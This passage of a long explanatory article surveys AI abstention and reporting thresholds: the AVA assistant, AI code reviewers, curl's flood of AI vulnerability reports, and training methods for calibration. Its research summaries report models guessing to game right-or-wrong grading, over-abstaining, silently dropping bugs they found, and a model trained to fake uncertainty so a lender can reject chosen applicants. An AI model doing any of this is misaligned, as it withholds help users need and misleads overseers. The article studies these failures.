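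| Final answers that were good | Experts, abstaining adviser | Experts, constant adviser | Others, abstaining adviser | Others, constant adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions 1–2 | 88% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Decisions 3–6, when the AI abstained twice | 82% | 85% | 84% | 93% |
| Decisions 7–8 | 87% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| All eight (weighted average) | 85% | 84% | 87% | 92% |

Over the whole session, abstention barely changed the experts' results and lowered everyone else's by around five points. Most of that loss came while the system was withholding advice that would have helped. A real system would try to withhold bad advice instead, so the loss should be smaller. But the experiment shows that a builder cannot count on greater trust in the remaining advice to make up for withholding good advice, especially when most users are not confident in the subject.

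### An assistant that explains why it abstains

When AVA, a research assistant for people who work on policy and international development, doesn't answer a question, it gives the user a reason and something to do next, unlike a message that says only "No advice available". Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning from AVA* how it works and what happened when they offered it to users in 116 countries.

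AVA answers questions from a library of World Bank reports, with links to the pages it used. Before AVA displays an answer, a second model checks each claim in the draft against those pages. It calculates what share of the claims have direct support and how well independent sources agree. If either figure is too low, or there is too little evidence for a full answer, AVA replies that it doesn't know, briefly explains what is missing and suggests other ways to ask.

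How often AVA abstained depended mostly on the size of its library. With about 50 reports, it abstained on 40% to 70% of questions. After the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10% and stayed there until the study ended in August. Many of the early abstentions were therefore due to missing documents rather than difficult questions, and a builder could reduce them by adding documents, without accepting weaker evidence.

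The researchers interviewed 20 users, and most welcomed the abstentions. Some reworded their question until they got an answer. Others took "I don't know" as a sign of a gap in the research. That inference is risky, because AVA searches only World Bank reports and other organisations may have studied the question. Clinicians in the hospital experiment may have made a similar mistake by treating a withheld prediction as a "no".

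Abstentions also seem to have made some people trust the answers they received. One interviewee said of AVA, "It does not fabricate." Interviewees reported no mismatches between AVA's claims and its sources, but they usually checked only when a claim was surprising or contained a number. If people check less because a system sometimes abstains, any errors in the answers it gives may do more harm.

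A few users disliked the abstentions. One said that if AVA kept abstaining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another found "I don't know" rude and wanted the system to ask what they had meant. Karnatak and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wester and colleagues, in which people found bare refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave a reason or pointed them elsewhere. That finding supports AVA's design, but the complaints show that giving a reason does not satisfy everyone.

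The study also tested whether AVA saved people time. The researchers randomly offered four-fifths of registrants immediate access and put the rest on a waiting list. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they said AI tools had saved them, or in how much extra work they had produced.

The paper's summary nevertheless associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week. That range comes from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once, and it appears to include a gap of about half an hour that existed before the study. Without that gap, the estimate is 1.8 to 3.3 hours, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Both groups reported smaller savings at the end than at the start, but the returning users' savings fell less.

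None of these comparisons isolates the effect of abstention, because everyone with access to AVA had the abstentions, the page links and the curated library together. The evidence about abstention comes mainly from interviews with people who had agreed to a follow-up after a survey and may have liked AVA more than most users did. About 73% of users never returned after their first session, and the study does not establish whether abstentions were a reason for any of them. A direct test would give some users a version of AVA that abstains and others a version that instead shows its best-supported draft with a hedge.

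AVA found nothing on the region one interviewee asked about, but offered useful material on another part of the world. As a compromise, the interviewee wanted AVA to tell the user this, then ask for a year, a mineral or a government agency to narrow the search. The user would get the nearest evidence, clearly labelled as being about somewhere else, without a doubtful answer to the original question.

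## Code review: which suspected bugs an AI reviewer should report

Programmers normally review each other's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, before merging them into the main code. An AI reviewer also reads the pull request and comments on lines that look wrong, for example because a loop stops one step early. It produces a list of suspected bugs, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer to a question. Its builder therefore has to decide how likely a suspected bug must be for the system to report it.

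A programmer can often check a reported bug by running the code on the input that should break it. The main harm of a false report is therefore probably that it wastes the programmer's time, which is already short. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review in the company's own projects was often measured in hours.

### Precision and recall of a list of findings

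Precision and recall, which the AlphaFold database's builders used to set their cutoff for protein pairs, also apply to a list of suspected bugs. Suppose a program has 10 bugs and the reviewer reports 20 findings, 8 of them real. Precision, the share of findings that are real, is 40%, and recall, the share of the program's bugs that are reported, is 80%. As with the protein pairs, lowering the threshold for reporting usually raises recall and lowers precision.

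As with protein pairs, precision is also lower when bugs are rarer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short, self-contained functions. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, 34.7% of rejected functions would be correct if 10% of all functions had a bug. With the same error rates, the share would be about 12% if 30% had a bug. The 34.7% rises to 59.2% under another set of labels for which functions are correct, so measured precision depends partly on who decides what a bug is.

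Some comments are useful without identifying a bug. The benchmark *CR-Bench* (2026) sorts comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, and calculates a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the combined number of bug hits and valid suggestions by the number of noise comments. If 6 of the 12 other findings in the example above are valid suggestions, precision is still 40%, but 70% of the comments are useful and the ratio is 14 to 6.

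### CriticGPT: an adjustable trade-off

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters often missed bugs in code. To help them, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that writes critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

The researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic model, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the planted bugs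 did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

The length of the list was adjustable after training. The system made the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques it chose the one with the highest value of

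reward score + k × number of comments.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. Adding k for each comment, with k = 0.1, gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With k = 0.3 the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. At higher values of k, critiques caught more of the serious problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could not determine the best setting for training ChatGPT, because they would have had to repeat the whole data collection at each one.

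CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone and much better than contractors working without it. They made false or trivial complaints less often than CriticGPT but more often than unaided contractors. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. At least on the short programs in the study, contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between covering serious problems and avoiding false or trivial complaints than any setting of CriticGPT alone.

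### Deployed reviewers: precision first

OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its Codex coding product, can search the whole codebase and run code. This improved both precision and recall, but its builders still had to choose a threshold. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each reported finding to have a high value of

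P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This is a relative of Chow's rule, with the developer's time included. Setting the expression to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

If catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust, the reviewer should report a suspected bug when the probability that it is real exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. For a spelling mistake whose correction saves one minute, the threshold is 15/11, which is more than 1, so the reviewer shouldn't report it even when certain. A serious bug can be worth reporting even when it is unlikely to be real, so the formula doesn't always favour short lists.

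By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures are a rough guide to precision, since authors may make a harmless change to satisfy a reviewer or ignore a correct but minor point. They don't measure how many bugs the reviewer withheld or never found. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team could treat a review without comments as a guarantee. The mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the software marked nothing may have made a similar mistake.

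During training, by contrast, OpenAI uses automated checks that catch as many errors as possible and accepts more false alarms. These false alarms take up no developer's time, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may become overcautious if training pushes it too hard to satisfy such checks.

Other products seem to use different thresholds. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex averaged about 0.9 comments per pull request, GitHub's Copilot 1.5 to 2.4 and Amazon Q 4.9 to 8.1. The ranges for Copilot and Amazon Q depend on whether the same company's AI product had written the code. The products reviewed different code, so the thresholds explain only part of the gap.

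### When the longer list pays

Suppose a program has 10 real bugs, and the builder can choose between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 6 | 40 |
| Real bugs found | 5 | 8 |
| False reports | 1 | 32 |
| Real bugs missed | 5 | 2 |
| Precision | 83% | 20% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |

Let T be the time a programmer spends on a false report and M the harm from a missed bug, expressed as time. The total loss is T + 5M with the strict list and 32T + 2M with the loose list. The loose list is better when 3M > 31T, or when M is more than about 10.3 times T. If a false report takes 15 minutes, the loose list is better once a missed bug does harm equal to more than about two hours and 35 minutes. If a false report takes four hours, the threshold is about 41 hours.

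Of the 34 findings that the lower threshold adds, only three are real bugs. The loose list's overall precision of 20%, or four false reports for each real bug, makes lowering the threshold look better than it is because it includes the six findings already reported at the higher threshold.

The calculation assumes that the programmer checks every finding. A programmer who has time to check only ten, and picks them at random from the loose list, will find two real bugs on average, fewer than the five on the strict list. Sorting the loose list by confidence removes this problem, because the first six findings are then the strict list and the programmer can stop whenever the rest no longer seem worth checking.

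### curl: the cost of too many reports

The project that maintains curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In early 2025 it received 32 reports, of which two described real vulnerabilities and six were worthless AI-written text, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (May 9, 2025). Assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members, Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

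*Refute-or-Promote* (Abhinav Agarwal, 2026) reports that AI-written submissions later pushed the share of confirmed vulnerabilities below 5%. At 5%, the team assesses 19 other reports for each real vulnerability. At four hours each, those 19 reports take 76 hours, and the people who submit them do almost none of that work. The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026.

The workload then grew. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring and that the problem is now a high volume of mostly accurate ones. A test of an Anthropic scanning service shows how much measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct finding. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, which the maintainers classified as follows.

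| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 91% if any real bug counts. Following the advice in the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it warned of. The scanner did rate 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, but Stenberg is still considering leaving the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

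Accurate reports can take longer to assess than false ones, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The worked example assigns no penalty to real findings, which is reasonable for serious bugs but not for flaws that no user would encounter. In October the overloaded curl team began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

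### curl: the flaws that AI audits found

The same project also provides some of the best evidence for long lists. Stenberg reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person. Earlier scans with several AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

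Most of the vulnerabilities are minor. The October release fixed 24, and researchers have shown that an attacker could use one bug fixed in that release to run code on a victim's computer, though only after a long series of unlucky events (*Daniel's week*, October 16, 2026). Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent, so AI probably contributed to most of these discoveries.

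An empty list can also mislead. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that Aisle then submitted 29 reports within days, and that the maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for Aisle, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid. The episode doesn't show whether the other two systems missed the flaws or found them and withheld them as too doubtful.

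### Reporting everything, then filtering

A builder can try to get both the recall of a long list and the precision of a short one by splitting the review into two steps. The first reports every suspected bug, and the second selects which ones to show the programmer.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* recommends asking an AI code reviewer to report every issue with a confidence level and an estimated severity, then ranking or filtering the results separately. It warns that when a prompt includes phrases such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", the model may find a bug and silently leave it out, so measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. For builders who want a single step, the guide suggests stating a concrete threshold, such as reporting any bug that could make a test fail. It gives no figures for how much either change helps.

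According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, its review product uses several agents to search for different kinds of bug, then checks the suspected bugs against how the code actually behaves. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of false findings could be higher, since engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. Reviews typically cost $15 to $25 each, so the verification step partly replaces programmers' time with spending on computing.

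A filter can beat a stricter threshold only if it adds information. Removing findings with low confidence scores just makes the threshold stricter, but a filter that runs the code can reject a false finding with a high score and keep a real one with a low score.

If a good filter removes 90% of the false reports on the loose list above and 10% of the real ones, it leaves 3.2 false reports and 7.2 real bugs on average, for a total cost of 3.2T + 2.8M. Leaving aside the cost of running the filter, this is better than the strict list whenever a missed bug costs more than a false report. A filter that removes half the false reports and a quarter of the real ones brings the total to 16T + 4M, which is better than the strict list only when a missed bug costs more than 15 times as much as a false report. The loose list with no filter is better than the strict list at a lower ratio than that. It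 is also better than the list from the good filter if a missed bug costs more than 36 times as much as a false report.

Abhinav Agarwal's field study shows how such filters can fail. Over 31 days, AI agents proposed about 171 security flaws in several widely used programs, and other agents tried to refute them. The process rejected about 79%, and four of the surviving findings received official vulnerability numbers. But ten reviewing agents all wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A separate agent exposed the mistake by compiling and testing the code. Agents from the same model family tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them provides less new information than running one test.

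The reviewing agents also made the opposite mistake when they unanimously rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. The finding was later revived and received a vulnerability number. Abhinav Agarwal relies on people to override the filter in such cases, but they can do this only if the system keeps its rejected findings where someone can read them.

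## Training a model to answer, hedge or abstain

How readily a language model guesses, hedges or abstains depends mainly on its training, although a prompt can make a code reviewer more or less cautious. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in maths, medicine and science, and stated in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

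### Why right-or-wrong grading leads to guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

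Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual grading discourages it. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets three right and scores 73, with 27 wrong answers. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

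Developers often use the same kind of grading as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a reward that gave abstentions and wrong answers the same score. When it had no documents to consult, the model abstained on about 15% of questions before this training and almost none afterwards.

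### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 60% chance is worth −0.6. The guesser in the example above gets −8 points under this scoring, while the model that abstained still gets 70. The threshold rule is Chow's rule on a different scale, with the loss for abstaining set to 1 − t.

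Wei and colleagues tried a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. They let Llama consult retrieved documents and averaged the results over four question sets. Compared with right-or-wrong training, wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4%.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on competition maths, each with a different penalty. The last two columns below apply the scoring rule to their results, in points per 100 questions.

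| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removes about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses almost 25 right ones. That increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

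Large penalties can also make training go wrong. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up answering nothing. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by the end of training it abstained on about 10% of them. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence score

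Another approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, then reward it for both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

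If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so a model that reports its confidence accurately scores p² on average. With a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.27 by stating 90%. Because p² increases with p, the model also scores highest by giving its most likely answer. And because p² is never negative, the model gains nothing by abstaining. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model states 10%.

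The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward accurate probabilities, can make a deliberately wrong answer the best policy. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a stated confidence of 30%, would score about −0.31 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would score 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a prediction game in which the model usually had little information. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, whereas with the squared error it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time.

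The main experiments compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error was the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | The same kind | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
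| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 points | 25 points |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training. Its calibration partly carried over to new subjects, but the average error there was still large, at 21 to 25 points. A variant first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated, with an error of 18 points outside maths, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the extra examples caused it to lose some of its existing knowledge.

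On HotpotQA, RLCR was better calibrated but ranked answers slightly worse than a simpler score, the average probability that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answer. RLCR's stated confidence placed a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler score, which had a calibration error of 36 points. A builder who needs only a threshold for familiar questions could skip RLCR and rescale the simpler score using questions with known answers. On new subjects, RLCR ranked answers better, at 68% against 60%.

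### One threshold for everyone or one for each user

Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers sets one confidence threshold for all users, whereas having it state its confidence lets each user apply their own. Someone choosing which archive box to open first might act on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, while someone checking a drug dose might need 95% confidence. A model trained with a 75% threshold would withhold some answers the first user could use and give some the second should not act on.

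| Chance that the answer is right | Penalty-trained model | What the archive user needs | What the dose checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Abstains | No answer | No answer |
| 70% | Abstains | Answer | No answer |
| 85% | Answers | Answer | No answer |
| 97% | Answers | Answer | Answer |

The archive user loses a useful lead held at 70% confidence. The more dangerous failure is the dose checker's, because an answer at 85% confidence looks the same as one at 97%. With calibrated scores, both users could make the right choice every time if they read the scores correctly, but the chest X-ray study showed that even specialists can make worse decisions after seeing a probability.

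*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the penalty reward over all thresholds gives the squared-error reward. Multiplying the penalty scores by 1 − t leaves the threshold unchanged and gives a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If the system releases an answer whenever t is below the stated confidence q, then averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives RLCR's rewards, 2q − q² and −q². Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for a user whose threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

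Wu and colleagues also tested how far calibration transfers. They trained a small model only on maths and then asked it about obscure facts, and it got about 6% of the answers right. Its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56% before training, and its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46. The researchers call calibration a transferable "meta-skill", but the confidence shown to a user of this model would still be far too high.

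### Letting the user state the threshold

In principle, a model could adjust how often it abstains to match a threshold that the user writes in the prompt. Early attempts to train such a model had little success. Wu and colleagues varied the threshold during training, but their model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt specified. Mohamadi and colleagues found that changing the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed their model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models.

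He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a likely cause in a routine step of the training method. The method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's rewards.

| Stated threshold | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
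|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 90% | −9, −9, 0, 0 | −4.5, −4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The division erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one in every group with only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three were rare. He and colleagues removed the division. Since the penalties at high thresholds would then have dominated the training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds.

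As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a small model trained this way increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. That accuracy was still below the 90% requested. When the model had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as one with ordinary training.

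Results were much worse on a benchmark of obscure facts. A larger version of the model was right on only 8% of these questions when it had to answer them all, and it missed the stated thresholds by 37 points on average. A model whose accuracy stayed at 8% at every threshold would miss them by about the same amount. Abstaining on more questions therefore hardly improved the model's accuracy on the ones it still answered.

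He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, using a score that rewards right answers and penalises errors according to each threshold. RLCR did better with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. The RLCR model they tested stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points, so the dose checker would have to choose between 90% and 100%. The model that reads the threshold from the prompt responded to one-point differences on competition maths. Its disadvantage is that the user learns only whether an answer passed, and has to ask again with another threshold to learn more.

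### Too much abstention

A model can also learn to withhold answers it would usually get right. *CalibraRL* (2026) took questions to which a model sometimes replied "I don't know" and checked its other replies to them. Those replies were mostly wrong on many of the questions, but they were right more than half the time on some and nearly always right on a few. The paper therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question based on how well the model does when it answers.

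How a developer teaches abstention affects how much of this happens. An older method, R-Tuning, finds questions the model cannot answer and trains it to imitate the reply "I don't know". Wei and colleagues applied it to questions a model had failed in all 256 attempts, and compared the result with that of using their penalty of 1. The figures are for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answering without documents to consult.

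| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 16% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Penalty of 1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 69% |

The two trained versions made about the same number of mistakes, but the R-Tuning version lost more than half of the original model's right answers, while the version trained with the penalty lost less than a fifth. R-Tuning trains the model by imitation, which probably teaches it that certain kinds of question call for "I don't know". Under the penalty, the model loses a point whenever it abstains on a question it would have got right, which pushes it back towards answering.

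Wu and colleagues suggest checking for over-abstention by making the model answer the questions on which it abstained and measuring the share it gets right. If the confidence threshold for answering was 75%, that share should be below 75%. A higher share means the model is withholding answers its user would have wanted.

### Do people's ratings punish hedging?

A program can't grade the answers to many questions, so developers also train models on people's ratings, usually through a reward model like CriticGPT's. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* makes a similar argument from more direct evidence. In ratings that developers use for this kind of training, people tended to give lower scores to text that expressed uncertainty.

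This preference doesn't always make a model abstain less. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, again without documents, training on preferences left Qwen's abstention rate at about 16% and raised Llama's from about 15% to 22%. Training with right-or-wrong rewards brought both rates close to zero. But abstaining is different from hedging, and a model could learn to drop "I'm not sure" from its answers while still declining some questions.

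### Training on what the reader learns

Raters judge how an answer reads, which may have little to do with how useful its hedges are. Band and colleagues, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), propose judging a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. A text is linguistically calibrated if it lets readers give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

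Suppose a reader has to use a model's short biography of a person to judge where she was born. If the biography confidently names the wrong city, the reader's judgment will be badly wrong. If it hedges every sentence equally, the reader can't tell which facts to trust. The best text states the known facts plainly and gives a probability for the doubtful one, such as "there is about a 30% chance that she was born in Lyon."

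Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. The model first learned from examples to include statements of confidence in its text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded texts that led a reader to make good forecasts, with a second language model standing in for the reader. The resulting model was better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, at similar accuracy, and the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

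This reward also discourages silent withholding, because a model that leaves out every doubtful detail avoids errors but gives its reader no help with questions about those details. Its weakness is that the simulated reader may not interpret hedges as people do. Real people almost never relied on an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", and a simulated reader that took the phrase more literally would teach the model to use hedges that people misread.

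### Learning when to hand over to a person

Like Chow's rule, the rewards described so far don't account for how well a person would do if the system abstained. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to take the person's accuracy into account. They count the model's error on a case if the model decides and the person's error if it defers. The best policy is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

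To learn this policy, the model gets one extra option, "defer", alongside the possible answers. Training rewards it for putting probability on the true answer and, whenever the person was right on that case, on "defer" as well. In symbols, the quantity to minimise on each case is

−log(probability of the true answer) − h × log(probability of "defer"),

where h is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true answer is A in 50% of similar cases, B in 30% and C in 20%, and the person is right in 60% of them. The formula is smallest when the model divides its probability in the proportions 50 : 30 : 20 : 60, which gives "defer" the largest share, 37.5%. If the person were right only 40% of the time, A would have the largest share and the system would answer.

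Unlike a fixed threshold, this training lets the model answer despite low confidence if the person would do worse. But it requires a record of what people decided on the same cases, and that record has to predict what they will do once the system is in use. People who decided every case themselves may behave differently when they receive only the deferred ones, as the hospital and galaxy experiments suggest. A system trained on one group of radiologists could also defer the wrong cases to another group.

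### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A builder who cannot retrain a model can still set a confidence threshold and withhold answers that fall below it. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on scientific claims and biomedical questions with six language models. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, while withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduced errors when a moderate share of questions was still answered. For these tasks, choosing a good threshold may matter more than choosing among the models.

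However, a threshold may have produced few errors on past cases by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this by using an upper limit on the true error rate instead of the observed rate. The builder collects questions with known answers, fixes a list of possible thresholds in advance, and calculates the limit for each one. The system then uses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the limit below the chosen maximum error rate.

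Suppose the builder wants at most 10% errors among released answers, with 95% certainty, and considers ten thresholds. Each threshold gets a tenth of the allowed 5% chance of failure, or 0.5%. In the simpler of the paper's two formulas, the upper limit is

observed error rate + √(log(1/0.005) / 2n),

where n is the number of test answers that pass the threshold. If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the limit is 6% + 5.1% = 11.1%, and the threshold fails. If 120 of 2,000 are wrong, the limit is 9.6%, and it passes. The paper's other formula, an exact calculation for counts of successes and failures, gives about 8.2% for the 1,000 answers and would accept the threshold. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is out of reach.

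Dividing the 5% among the thresholds is essential, because one is more likely to pass by luck when many are tried. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this step, but their printed algorithm omits it and tries every score in the data as a threshold. A builder who wants the guarantee should divide the 5% as the proof does.

Like the guarantee for conformal sets, this one holds only on average and only if future questions resemble the test questions. It also does not ensure that the system will answer many questions.

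Rabanser shows that a dishonest builder can use the same tools to train a model to appear uncertain about chosen cases while its overall accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to turn away a group of applicants and blame the model's uncertainty. He proposes an audit that compares confidence with accuracy on a reference set, combined with cryptographic proof that the lender ran the audited model. The audit works only if the reference set includes people like those the lender is turning away.

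### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The spec also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

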